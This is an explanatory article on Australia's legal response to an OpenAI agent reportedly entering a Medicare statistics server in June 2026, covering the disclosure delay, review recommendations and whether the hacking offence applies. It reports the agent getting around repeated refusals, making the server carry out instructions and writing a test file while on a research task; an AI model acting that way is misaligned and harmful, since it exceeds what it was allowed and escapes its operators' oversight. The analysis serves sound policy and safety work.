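# Australia's plan to change its criminal law after an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare website

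## The June 2026 incident and the legal terms needed to follow the response

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, entered an Australian government website without permission. An AI agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions to complete a task, such as browsing websites or running code, without a person approving each one. Services Australia, the federal agency that runs the national health insurance system, Medicare, uses the website to publish Medicare statistics. Nobody has reported evidence that the agent reached any patient's records. The government did not learn of the intrusion for almost three months, and when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it in September, his ministers could not say whether anyone had broken the law. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, including one that officials consider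 options for reforming the criminal law. No bill or draft offence had appeared by early December.

### What the agent did

The most detailed chronology comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that Katy Gallagher, the minister in charge of Services Australia, tabled in Parliament on 23 November after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) puts them in order, with times in Australian Eastern Standard Time. OpenAI had asked an unreleased internal model to research medical spending. The model ran without the safeguards usual in public products. The agent first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal agency that compiles health statistics. Between about four and five in the morning on Friday 19 June, it got into Services Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting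 Service and retrieved both public and non-public data. It was still 18 June in the United States, so many accounts give that date.

Albanese used that earlier date when he described the episode to reporters in New York. In the transcript, *Press conference* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026), he said the agent was repeatedly blocked while looking for information, tried other ways of getting it, and in doing so gained access to areas it had no authority to enter. Services Australia had also told him that the agent wrote files to the internal server. It is disputed whether the agent got past the kind of barrier the hacking offence requires.

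Albanese and OpenAI describe the agent's task slightly differently. Albanese said that OpenAI's research team was using the model for internet research into public spending on medicine. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the access happened "during internal training and evaluation", when a company gives a model tasks in order to improve or measure it. Both descriptions can be true, because a real question about health spending can be used as an exercise. But if the task was an exercise, OpenAI's staff may not have wanted the answer, which would matter to anyone trying to prove what the company intended.

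Information Age quotes the email in which OpenAI's security team eventually told Services Australia what the agent had reached. According to the email, the agent had needed no private account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server and read it back. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials, deleted any data, or set up continuing access for itself.

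Ministers drew the same distinction between the server and the records. Richard Marles, acting prime minister while Albanese was abroad, called the impact "relatively minor". Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that he told reporters the incident concerned aggregated medical statistics, that the agent had accessed no individual's medical data, and that the system had not been compromised in any way. The last assurance is hard to reconcile with an email about an outside program leaving a file on the server. Albanese was more careful, saying that there was no evidence of a *broader* compromise of the agency's network and that he did not believe at that stage that the agent had accessed personal information. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, was helping with a forensic investigation.

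Medicare was one of at least four Australian government websites involved, according to a Reuters report of 25 September, The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that by 6 October OpenAI had confirmed its agents had accessed data in at least five, some federal and some state. Two of them belong to the state of New South Wales. The state's premier, Chris Minns, disclosed the first, a research database of the Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research, soon after Albanese's announcement. The second is a National Parks and Wildlife Service web application with historical information about fires. It was also breached in June, but OpenAI did not tell the state until 1 October, according to Xinhua's *Australian state reports second OpenAI website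 breach* (2026), which adds that investigators had found no unauthorised access to personal information there.

### The delay in disclosure

OpenAI says it did not know what its agent had done until August. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reported that the company found the Australian incidents while reviewing its training records, after the discovery that its agents had hacked into Hugging Face, an American technology firm. The review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company's security team had documented the Medicare incident internally by 12 August. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia at least 29 days later, at 2.42 am on Thursday 10 September.

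The email went to an address for security tip-offs from the public, which nobody monitored around the clock, according to the wire report in The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). Services Australia's cyber security team found the email during its daily check of the inbox at 2.12 pm on Friday 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived. Staff began checking whether the weakness was real on Monday 14 September. They confirmed it on Tuesday, and the agency reported the matter to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of the Signals Directorate.

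Services Australia told Gallagher about the incident at the end of that week. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute all learned of it about nine days after the email, which matches Albanese's recollection that he and his office found out on the weekend. The tabled messages show that government staff worried OpenAI might publish the story before the government was ready to. Albanese spoke to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and then announced the incident from New York on the evening of 23 September (24 September in Australia).

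The government announced the incident 97 days after the access occurred. For the first 83 days, OpenAI held the information. It was unnoticed in the company's records until the security team wrote it up, by 12 August at the latest. The government had the information for the remaining 14 days. Ax Sharma, head of research at the security firm Manifold Security, considered the failure to notice more revealing than the failure to report. In *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), Sharma argued that if a laboratory with OpenAI's resources cannot see its own agent probing someone else's system as it happens, ordinary organisations that use agents should assume they cannot either, unless they monitor what the agents do.

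The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led the review that Albanese ordered. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* judges the timeliness and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate, but the company's later engagement constructive. It also concludes that the government had designed and tested its incident procedures for malicious attacks, and that they do not suit a novel event of this kind. Officials were unsure whether the incident was new, so they did not consider the policy and regulatory implications early.

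### The apology and the evidence to Parliament

OpenAI published its apology in a blog post on 28 September, which was 29 September in Australia. The company said that its models had accessed Australian government websites "in ways they were not authorised to", and that it should have handled its response better. The first admission matters more legally because hacking offences generally require a lack of authority, though it does not amount to a guilty plea. OpenAI also promised a task force based in Australia and offered to support government work with credits from a $1 billion fund for protecting essential services. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports a mild reply from Albanese, who described the company as constructive and open since the breach became public.

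A week later, on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared in Sydney before the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, the federal parliamentary committee that Albanese had referred the incident to. Altman had declined to come. Kwon opened with another apology. He said the company had waited to speak to those affected because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it had since learned to inform people even when it had only some of the facts. He called the breaches accidental and "not super-sophisticated". He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the intrusion if OpenAI had not written to it.

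An accident is a poor basis for any charge that requires intention. But the company's staff overlooked a simple intrusion for weeks, which raises the question of how closely anyone was supervising the model. A court would have to consider that question under a law based on carelessness or a failure to take precautions. The admission that the agency might never have noticed the intrusion also shows how much the authorities depended on the company to report itself, and any new penalty would have to take that into account.

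Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly, and that it would welcome a rule making such reports mandatory. OpenAI was reviewing its agents' test runs back to November 2025 and would add monitoring while it trained new models. The review involved about 50 petabytes of data and around 7,000 dedicated processors, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. OpenAI had by then informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Kwon said he knew of no Australian cases beyond those already public.

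Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, gave evidence on the same day. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the committee that the company had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none, and that it would have told the government of any breach within days. But Anthropic's agents have hacked other organisations' websites, so the legal question also concerns other AI companies, even if only OpenAI is involved in the Australian case so far.

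That question had been open from the first day. Albanese said in New York that the government would seek urgent advice on whether any offences had occurred and whether to refer the matter to the Australian Federal Police. Marles also asked the task force to examine whether current laws were fit for what AI can now do. By 29 September the government planned to pursue criminal charges if possible, but it had not yet determined who was legally responsible. Toby Walsh, chief scientist at the University of New South Wales' AI Institute, argued for prosecution, telling Reuters, "We would prosecute humans who did such hacking." The comparison has force, but it also shows why prosecution is difficult. A human hacker intends the steps they take, whereas in June software took the steps and the people who had started it had not chosen them.

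### AI agents, developers and operators

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. To turn one into an agent, engineers connect it to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and run it in a loop. The model receives a goal and produces an action, other software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model uses that result to produce the next action. The loop ends when the model's output marks the task as finished or when it reaches some limit. A person normally supplies the goal and decides which tools the agent may use. The model generates every action after that, and a long task can involve hundreds of steps that nobody reads at the time. An instruction to research medical spending therefore leaves largely open which websites the agent will visit and what it will try when one of them refuses a request.

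Misaligned behaviour means actions by an AI model that its developer or operator did not intend. OpenAI classified the Medicare incident this way, and iTnews' *NSW National Parks web app accessed by OpenAI agent* gives the same classification for the fire application. The term is technical and does not settle any legal question. An agent can be misaligned without malfunctioning if it pursues exactly the goal it was given but uses means that the people in charge would have ruled out if asked. Kwon contrasted this with deliberate misuse, where someone directs an agent at a target. Deliberate misuse is easier for criminal law to deal with because it can look to the person who gave the order.

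The developer of a model is the company that builds and trains it. The operator is the person or company that sets an agent to work. If a hospital buys access to a model and has it answer billing queries, the hospital is the operator and the company that trained the model is the developer. The developer decides how to train the model and which safeguards to build in. The operator chooses the task, tools and permissions, and is usually better placed to watch the agent run. OpenAI was both in the Medicare incident, so responsibility doesn't need to be divided between two companies, but a general law would have to cover cases where the developer and operator are separate.

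### Crimes, fault and civil penalties

The Criminal Code, a schedule to the Criminal Code Act 1995, contains Australia's main federal offences and the rules for deciding who is guilty of them. The Code divides every offence into physical elements and fault elements. A physical element is conduct, a result of conduct, or a circumstance in which the conduct or the result occurs. If a man uses a colleague's computer without permission and wipes a file, his typing is the conduct, the lack of permission is a circumstance, and the loss of the file is a result.

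A fault element is the state of mind, or the degree of carelessness, that the law requires for a physical element. The Code lists four, and an individual offence may specify others.

- **Intention.** A person intends conduct if he means to engage in it. He intends a result if he means to bring it about or is aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events.
- **Knowledge.** A person knows of a circumstance or a result if he is aware that it exists or will exist in the ordinary course of events.
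- **Recklessness.** A person is reckless if he is aware of a substantial risk and takes it although, given what he knows, taking it is unjustifiable.
- **Negligence.** A person is negligent if he falls so far short of the care a reasonable person would take, and the risk is so high, that the conduct merits criminal punishment.

The prosecution must prove each physical element, and the fault element that goes with it, beyond reasonable doubt. If an offence doesn't specify a fault element, the Code requires intention for conduct and recklessness for circumstances and results. Parliament can also remove the need to prove fault by declaring strict or absolute liability. The accused has a defence of honest and reasonable mistake about the facts under strict liability but not under absolute liability.

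Intention, knowledge and recklessness depend on what someone actually meant or was aware of. Negligence depends on a comparison with what a reasonable person would have done, so a court can find it without showing that anyone foresaw the harm. This difference is important for AI agents because a court cannot convict the agent itself. Federal offences apply to persons, which includes human beings and companies but not AI agents. A prosecutor would have to attribute the conduct to a human being or a company, and then show that the same human being or company had the required fault. For companies, the Code has special rules on whose acts and state of mind count, known as corporate criminal responsibility.

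A civil penalty is a fine that a court imposes for breaking a rule, without a criminal conviction or the possibility of prison. Typically a regulator brings the case, and it need only prove the breach on the balance of probabilities, meaning that the breach is more likely than not. Many civil penalty rules require no proof of any state of mind. The fines can be very large, and they are not necessarily smaller than criminal fines. Because a company cannot go to prison, the main differences for it between a civil penalty and a criminal one are the standard of proof and the stigma of a criminal record. The difference is much greater for a company's officers, who can face prison for a criminal offence.

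## What the government promised in November 2026

When the government announced the intrusion in September, it wanted advice on whether OpenAI had committed an offence, and it ordered a review that would consider, among other things, whether the existing offences were adequate. No charge has followed. The review led to the announcement of 10 November, in which the government accepted that officials should consider changing the criminal law.

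### What the review had to examine

PM&C published the terms of the rapid review on Thursday 24 September, the day Australians learned of the incident. The *Terms of Reference* cover reporting rules for AI incidents, how agencies share information, AI firms' duties to cooperate, the adequacy of existing law, and the security of government networks. The reviewers had to judge how well existing law deters such incidents, and whether the current offences, liabilities, penalties and means of enforcement are "sufficient and effective".

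Deterrence is narrower than blame, since a penalty deters only people who would act differently because of it. In June, the people who could have acted differently were those who trained the model, gave it tools and decided how closely to watch it. A review that starts from deterrence will therefore tend to look at what companies do before an agent misbehaves. The review's terms did not ask the reviewers to decide whether OpenAI was guilty of anything.

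PM&C carried out the review with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Australian Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. The Office of AI also took part, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which draws on the Prime Minister's media release. Neither list of participants includes the Attorney-General's Department, which advises the government on criminal law, or the Australian Federal Police. That may be one reason the review named options for reform and left the choice to others.

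The work took just under seven weeks. On 10 November the government published the 18 recommendations but held back the report behind them, and Albanese suggested national security was the reason, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). At first, the public had to rely on ministers for an account of the reviewers' findings. Marles said the report made clear that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections in place right now". PM&C has since put the full text on its website. The executive summary is less positive than Marles was, and calls for agencies to replace old technology, keep fewer systems connected to the internet and use AI more to defend themselves.

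### The text of Recommendation 8

Recommendation 8 gives the work on criminal law to the Attorney-General's Department. The department must consult the Federal Police, the Department of Home Affairs (which handles national security and cyber security policy) and other agencies. Its task is to "consider options to reform the criminal law to improve AI safety". The recommendation names two options for it to explore:

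- **Criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance".** A company would commit a crime by breaking AI safety rules in an especially serious way.
- **A standalone "failure to prevent" offence.** A company would commit a crime if it was responsible for developing an AI model that "engages in harmful conduct" and it "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm".

The recommendation joins the two options with "and/or", so officials could propose either or both. It introduces them with "including", so officials could also propose something else, such as amending the existing hacking offence or changing the rules on corporate criminal responsibility. They could also advise that no reform is needed.

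The option of criminal penalties for non-compliance depends on general AI safety rules that the government has in mind but Parliament has not yet passed. Parliament could add the other option, a standalone offence, to the Criminal Code at any time, although a court would have less guidance in deciding which steps were reasonable if no regulator had yet set a standard.

The recommendation does not settle how bad non-compliance must be to count as egregious, or what kind of harm would trigger the new offence. In the Medicare incident, which prompted the proposal, an agent entered a government server and left a file there, but nobody has shown that any patient suffered as a result. A definition of harm limited to physical injury or financial loss would exclude that incident.

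### Which words bind the government

The ministers who presented the recommendations used stronger language. Tony Burke, the Minister for Home Affairs and Cybersecurity, told the press conference there should never be "an argument that someone didn't know the computer was loaded". He also said the criminal law had to be "up to date for how this new technology is able to act".

Burke was adapting the excuse of a person who fires a gun believing it to be empty. In Criminal Code terms, he was objecting to a defence based on lack of knowledge, which is much weaker against a charge of negligence. But by saying "never", he went further than the recommendation. Under the failure-to-prevent option, a company that had taken reasonable steps would be innocent even if its model had done serious harm, and its honest ignorance of a danger might help to show that its precautions were reasonable.

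None of this has legal force. A minister's remark at a press conference doesn't change the law, and a government cannot bind Parliament by accepting a recommendation. It is a political commitment, and its extent depends on the wording. In the media release, as quoted in Bot Mutiny, the government accepts the recommendations and "has commenced work to implement them". If a recommendation is to consider options, the government could keep its promise in full by considering them, without ever introducing an offence.

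Burke's statement is a better guide to what ministers want, and it will be awkward for the government if nothing comes of it. But his department is only one of those to be consulted. The Attorney-General's Department leads the work, and its advice may be more cautious than his remarks.

Recommendation 3 is also that the government should "consider" making AI companies report safety incidents within a fixed time. On the day it accepted that wording, the government went further and said that companies would have to notify it rapidly of incidents, under a law that a new regulator would enforce. Ministers made no equivalent commitment on criminal law. Albanese's position, as the news agency AAP put it in The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026), was that companies "could face criminal charges" for failing to prevent harmful conduct.

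| Measure | The government's position on 10 November | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing offences in the Criminal Code | In need of updating, according to Burke | Law |
| Safety duties for AI companies, including incident notification | To form part of the AI Standards | Promised, with no bill yet |
| AI safety regulator | To enforce the duties with "significant penalties" | Promised, with no bill yet |
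| Criminal penalties for egregious non-compliance | Officials to consider | Under consideration |
| Failure-to-prevent offence | Officials to consider | Under consideration |

Some coverage blurred these categories. Jacqueline So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, wrote that the government "has established" the regulator and "is requiring" companies to report incidents, although both the regulator and the reporting requirement still depend on legislation. Information Age reported a plan to "update criminal laws", which is a fair reading of Burke but overstates Recommendation 8.

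Albanese was least clear about the incident that prompted the plan. He did not directly answer when reporters asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, or whether the June incident would have breached the new laws had they been in force. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian reported that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties over the incident. At the end of September, the government had still hoped to bring charges if it could.

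The government may be changing the law because current law doesn't cover what happened. Prosecutors might also have had a workable offence but too little evidence of intention, or have thought a trial not worthwhile after an incident whose direct effects Albanese called "minor". The government has not said which explanation is right. A new offence would ordinarily apply only to conduct after it took effect, so it would not ordinarily cover this incident.

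### Why the reviewers wanted stronger consequences

The review covers criminal law in "Criminal offences and regulation", a chapter of at most two pages that begins on page 17. The chapter is in the part of the report on how companies should develop AI safely, so the review places criminal law among the ways to make developers careful. It follows a chapter on regulatory frameworks and international approaches. A later part of the report covers how the government handles incidents.

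PM&C argues in the executive summary that AI companies have strong commercial reasons to build more capable systems quickly, so regulation should create "equally strong incentives for safety, backed by meaningful consequences for harmful ...". It says the need is pressing because further incidents are likely, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed comparable ones outside Australia. The reviewers thought the Medicare incident mattered more for what it revealed about Australia's readiness for a worse incident than for the damage it did.

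This economic argument is reasonable. A company that releases a model early gains the revenue, while a government agency whose server the model enters bears much of the cost. A penalty moves some of that cost back to the company. But any sufficiently large penalty would do this, so it is not a reason to choose a criminal penalty over a civil one. The case for a criminal offence has to rest on something other than money, such as the stigma of a conviction or the threat of prison for individuals.

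The reviewers expect the behaviour of advanced AI systems to remain "difficult to predict, monitor and control", and they accept that even the developers do not know the full extent of the risks. If they are right, a law that punished only companies that foresaw a particular harm would apply to very few of them. A duty to take reasonable steps suits the problem better, though a court would still have to decide what is reasonable when nobody fully understands the danger.

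The reviewers also want the government and the companies to work closely together, because developers know best what their models can do. Recommendation 1 is for more engagement with the leading AI companies, including OpenAI's Australian task force, and possibly for staff exchanges. Under Recommendation 2, the government would keep encouraging these companies to set up research, training and safety work in Australia "to maximise leverage" with them. The reviewers are therefore asking the government to consider both exchanging staff with these companies and prosecuting them. They acknowledge this tension in the executive summary, where they call for collaboration and accountability to "work together". The tension is greatest in incident reporting, because a company that fears prosecution has a reason not to report incidents.

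### From existing law to mandatory standards

The government's National AI Plan, published in December 2025, relied on existing laws and on regulators adapting them as problems arose. The government was not planning a general AI law at the time. The plan's section on harms, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, lists reviews of particular areas, including copyright, healthcare regulation and software in medical devices.

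The national AI plan did involve criminal law. Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians* (2025) mentions the criminalisation of technology-facilitated abuse, such as deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings made with AI. A person who makes an abusive deepfake chooses to do it and uses AI as a tool, whereas the 2026 proposal concerns a company whose model does something the company never chose.

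In April 2026 the Australian Government repeated that it would rely on existing law, writing in its *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) that established laws "remain the foundation" for dealing with the risks of AI. On 10 July Andrew Charlton, speaking for the government, said it would pursue AI safety "through every relevant agency and regulator", using existing laws with new powers and tougher enforcement where necessary. Kate Chaney, an independent member of Parliament, published his remarks in *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026). In November the government promised a dedicated AI safety regulator.

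The change of direction had begun by then, and the Medicare incident did not cause it. Albanese announced mandatory AI Standards in a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July. The agent had entered the Medicare server almost four weeks earlier, but nobody in the government learned of it until September.

The standards Albanese described in July were largely meant to speed up approvals, make it simpler to check compliance with energy, water and safety requirements, and give artists and journalists control over the use of their work to train AI models, according to the governing Australian Labor Party's *AI in Australia's interests* (2026). The party promised a separate statement on consumer safety in the following weeks. Albanese also spoke of protecting national security, but said he did not want to legislate for "every possible eventuality or risk", because Australia might then miss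 out on investment altogether, as Capital Brief's *Mandatory AI standards to hit parliament next year* reports.

The incident changed the purpose of the standards. By 25 September, two days after Albanese's announcement in New York, The Straits Times had reported that the laws planned for 2027 might include mandatory reporting of breaches. By 10 November the government had added the regulator and duties on security, risk management and independent testing. It put forward the criminal proposal at the same time, but that was the only major part of the package on which it was still considering options.

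### The timetable for legislation

Albanese said in July that he would consult industry and the states before taking the legislation to Parliament in early 2027, according to the Broome Advertiser's *Anthony Albanese unveils world first AI framework*. The National Cabinet, made up of the Prime Minister and the state and territory leaders, then agreed to work together on the new national laws. Albanese said the federal Parliament would legislate them "early next year" and linked them to the location of data centres and the protection of water and power supplies, according to a transcript published by the Prime Minister of Australia. On 1 December, Information Age still gave 2027 as the year for AI safety legislation.

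That date is for the AI Standards. Recommendation 8 doesn't commit the government to putting a criminal offence in the same bill, and it might not, because the Attorney-General's Department began work only in November and an offence that carries a criminal conviction needs careful drafting. Criminal penalties for breaking the standards would fit naturally in the bill that creates the standards. The failure-to-prevent offence could follow later as an amendment to the Criminal Code. Labor has no majority in the Senate, the upper house, so either measure would need votes from outside the government.

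### Responses to the proposal

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would work with the government on drafting the legislation and was examining the recommendations, according to an Australian Financial Review report cited by So. The statement leaves open whether OpenAI would accept a criminal offence. At the parliamentary hearing in October, Kwon had welcomed mandatory incident reporting, which is much less demanding for a company.

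Toby Walsh, who in September had wanted OpenAI prosecuted, thought the people in charge of AI companies should be criminally liable. "These companies are incredibly wealthy, and it's almost impossible to fine them enough," he told the Guardian. If he is right about fines, a criminal offence that applies only to companies will not help much, because a convicted company also pays a fine. Recommendation 8 does not expressly offer criminal liability for executives, and its failure-to-prevent option mentions only the company that developed the model.

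Olivia Shen, an expert on national security and AI, was more concerned about setting the right level of punishment. She told AAP that the government might use its digital duty of care bill as a benchmark. Under that bill, then before Parliament, social media companies could pay up to $109.2 million for failing to protect users from harmful content. A lower figure for AI companies would look like "a slap on the wrist", she said, while a much higher one might discourage them from investing. She also pointed out that Australia is a small market, which companies could leave more easily than the European Union, where the largest technology firms have paid data protection fines of about $2 billion and kept operating.

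Shen was discussing penalties in general, but her point about companies leaving applies especially to criminal law. Prosecutors can much more easily pursue a company with staff, offices and assets in Australia than one that only supplies software over the internet. The reviewers wanted AI companies to set up in the country partly to gain leverage over them. If the threat of prosecution keeps them away, fewer companies will be easy to prosecute under the stronger law.

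Anna-Maria Arabia, the newly named chief executive of the Australian Council on AI Strategy, took a similar view of the regulator. She supported the standards but thought the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the supply chain for the most advanced AI. To do that, she said, the country had to attract the computing power that companies use to train models, and the main obstacle was the existing copyright licensing arrangements. Albanese has promised that artists will keep control of their work. By her reasoning, that part of the AI Standards could make the regulator less effective.

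The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers and publishes Information Age, wanted the government to set clear requirements for the people who test high-risk models and investigate serious incidents. "Where are those people in the plan?" asked its chief executive, Prins Ralson. Prosecutors would also face a shortage of experts. To convict a company of failing to take reasonable steps, they would need experts to tell a court what a careful developer would have done, and many of the best-qualified people work for companies that might be on trial.

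## Whether the existing hacking offence covers what the agent did

Albanese did not say in November whether OpenAI had broken the law. According to OpenAI, its agent did almost all of the conduct required for the main federal hacking offence in the Criminal Code. The offence also requires that the data was restricted, which is in doubt because it depends on how the agent got in, and the published accounts conflict. A prosecutor would also have to prove intention and knowledge, which is harder when software chose the steps.

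The federal computer offences are in Part 10.7 of the Code. Parliament added them through the *Cybercrime Act 2001*, which also repealed older offences in the Crimes Act 1914. They cover some conduct outside Australia. They also leave state computer offences in force, which matters for the two New South Wales websites that OpenAI's agents entered.

### What section 478.1 requires

Section 478.1 is the closest match to the June incident. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), Blaine Hattie, principal at Sutton Laurence King Lawyers, named it as the relevant example but could not say whether anyone had committed an offence.

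Under the *Criminal Code Act 1995* (Office of Parliamentary Counsel, 2026), a person commits the offence if they intentionally cause restricted data to be accessed or modified, knowing that the access or modification is unauthorised. The maximum penalty is two years in prison. This is the law as in force on 18 February 2026, four months before the incident.

Part 10.7 defines most of these words. Access includes displaying, copying or moving data and, if the data is a program, running it. Modification means altering or removing data, or adding to it. Access or modification is unauthorised if the person is "not entitled to cause" it. Data is restricted if it is held in a computer and an access control system "associated with a function of the computer" restricts access to it.

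*Hackers, Fraudsters and Botnets*, a parliamentary committee's report on cyber crime, labels the offence "Hacking password protected data". The definition does not mention passwords, though they are the usual case. A system that admitted only certain computers, or showed staff more files than it showed the public, would also control access.

Access is the easiest element to prove. The agent retrieved statistics, obtained a list of files, and read parts of the server's program files and settings. Each of these involved the server sending data out. In an email that Information Age quotes, OpenAI's security team also wrote that the agent had found a way "to make the server carry out instructions". If those instructions ran a program on the server, that was also access, regardless of what the agent read.

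### Whether OpenAI caused the access

The agent is not a person, so it cannot commit the offence, and the question is whether OpenAI caused what the agent did. Under section 476.2, a person causes access if their conduct "substantially contributes to it", and under section 476.1 a computer function may produce the access "directly or indirectly". Neither rule requires a human to have typed the command that opened the file.

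On that test the prosecution has the better case. OpenAI's staff trained the model, connected it to the internet, gave it a question about medical spending and ran it without the safeguards usual in public products. The agent would not have visited the Medicare server otherwise. OpenAI also could not easily argue that someone else's free choice came in between. A man whose friend borrowed his car and used it in a robbery might argue that, because a court can hold the friend responsible, and it cannot do that with the agent.

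OpenAI could still argue that building and running a model is too remote from one intrusion among billions of runs, nearly all of them uneventful. This argument has some force, because the Code doesn't say how large a contribution must be to count as substantial. OpenAI could also blame the portal for having a weakness the agent could find. That argument is less promising, because a substantial contribution need not be the only one, just as a burglar who climbs through a window has caused the entry even if the owner left it open.

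### Whether the access was unauthorised

Much of what the agent did on the site was probably lawful. Services Australia put the portal online for public use, and researchers and academics regularly drew aggregated figures from it. An agent that requested the same figures was using the portal as intended. Under section 476.2, access does not become unauthorised "merely because" a person has an ulterior purpose, so OpenAI was entitled to collect public statistics even if it only wanted to train or test a commercial product.

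OpenAI's difficulty begins with the non-public material. Apart from official powers such as warrants, Part 10.7 does not list what entitles a person to see data, so a court would have to work out what Services Australia had allowed visitors to do. OpenAI made that easier when it admitted in its apology that the access was not authorised. A defence lawyer could argue that the company meant "authorised" in its everyday sense and was writing with hindsight in September. Hindsight is relevant to what OpenAI knew in June, but it doesn't affect whether the agent had permission.

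Section 478.1 covers unauthorised access to data only if a system restricted access to that data. If an agency mistakenly left a confidential spreadsheet on an open web page, a stranger who downloaded it would not commit this offence, even if they knew it was confidential and had no right to it. The dispute over how the agent got in matters because the Medicare data might also have been unrestricted.

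### Three accounts of how the agent got in

The account most favourable to OpenAI came from The Record, a cyber security news site. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined old copies of the portal's code that the Internet Archive had saved. The portal had required no login for more than a decade. An upgrade in March 2025 added a login page but also switched on guest access, which signed in any visitor automatically without a name or password. The portal's own code sent people who wanted Medicare statistics to the guest entrance, so the agent may simply have gone where the site directed it.

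If everything the agent obtained was available to any guest, section 478.1 does not apply, because no system restricted the data and OpenAI had as much right to it as anyone else. Calling the data "non-public" would not help the government, because the definition depends on whether the computer restricts access, not on how an agency describes its files. Some of the material may already have been public. According to Martin, the published code may have included in full the internal file names that Albanese mentioned, and it showed how the server's folders were organised.

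But the archived code is limited evidence. The copy The Record relied on dates from April 2025, about fourteen months before the agent's visit, and Services Australia may have changed the portal in between. The code also shows only where the site sent visitors, not what the agent did there.

Albanese said the site repeatedly refused the agent's requests and the agent found a way around the refusals, but he did not describe the technique. If the server refused the requests because the agent wasn't allowed to see the data, it was controlling access and the data was restricted. A refusal because a request was badly formed or the server was busy would not show that. The agent had also tried and failed to get data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare before it turned to the Medicare portal. Any refusals by the institute's site would not show that the Medicare server restricted anything.

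OpenAI's email gives a different account. Its security team says the agent got the server to obey commands submitted through the public reporting page, without a private login. This is strong evidence that the access was unauthorised, because the page is meant for ordering health statistics, not for giving the server commands. Both sides could use this account to argue about whether the data was restricted. A prosecutor would say that only people with private accounts were allowed this kind of control, and that the agent got around the restriction. The defence would say that the agent was never asked for an account, so there was no restriction to get around.

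The prosecutor's reading is better, provided that the server was set up to keep ordinary visitors away from those files. The definition requires a system that restricts access, but that system can have flaws. If a flaw made data unrestricted, any successful break-in would prove that no offence had occurred. But the defence would be right if the administrators had never restricted the files and had just assumed that nobody would ask for them.

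| Account | Was the data restricted? | Was the access unauthorised? | Result under section 478.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guest entrance gave the agent everything it obtained | No | Probably not | No offence |
| The agent got around repeated refusals | Yes, if the refusals came from a system controlling access to that data | Yes | Physical elements present |
| The agent made the server carry out instructions | Yes, if the server was set up to keep visitors away from those files | Yes | Physical elements probably present |

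These accounts may describe different stages of one visit. The agent could have entered as a guest, been refused when it asked for more, and then found that the reporting page passed instructions to the server. That sequence is consistent with what Services Australia's own staff found in September, that the portal was vulnerable. It is also consistent with OpenAI's email, and the company had no obvious reason to make its agent's conduct sound worse than it was.

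Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, was more doubtful. In September, two months before Gallagher tabled the correspondence, he told The Record it was unclear whether the episode was "a hack in the normal sense of the term", and wondered why an AI agent reading a website was getting so much attention. An agent that creates files on a server is doing more than reading a website, but his caution about the word "hack" is reasonable while the details remain secret.

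Martin reports that, according to an analysis by the non-profit research lab Transluce, groups of agents previously linked to OpenAI used recognised attack techniques against other sites in May and June. The targets were the Institute of Health and Welfare, a digital library at the University of New Mexico and a site called Data USA. The agents had data-gathering tasks unrelated to hacking. OpenAI replied that much of this activity overlapped with cases it was already investigating. The pattern makes an attack on the Medicare portal more believable, but a court would need evidence about that server. The failed approach to the institute could in theory support a separate charge, because the Code also punishes attempts, but the prosecution would again have to prove intention and knowledge.

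The agent's activity logs would probably settle the matter, but neither OpenAI nor the government had released them when The Record published its article on 25 September. In its email, OpenAI had offered Services Australia a briefing and "supporting evidence", so investigators may know much more than the public does. Without the logs, a defence lawyer could show the archived code to a witness from Services Australia and ask why the agency's own site had sent visitors to the guest entrance. That could make it harder for the prosecution to prove beyond reasonable doubt that access was restricted.

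### Whether the test file counts as modification

Modification includes adding to data, and section 478.1 sets no minimum size and requires no damage, so even the small, harmless test file the agent created could be enough.

The file must, however, have modified *restricted* data. A new file doesn't alter any existing one, so a prosecutor would have to argue that the agent added to a protected collection of data, such as a folder that only administrators could write to. If ordinary visitors could make the server save files there, the argument would probably fail.

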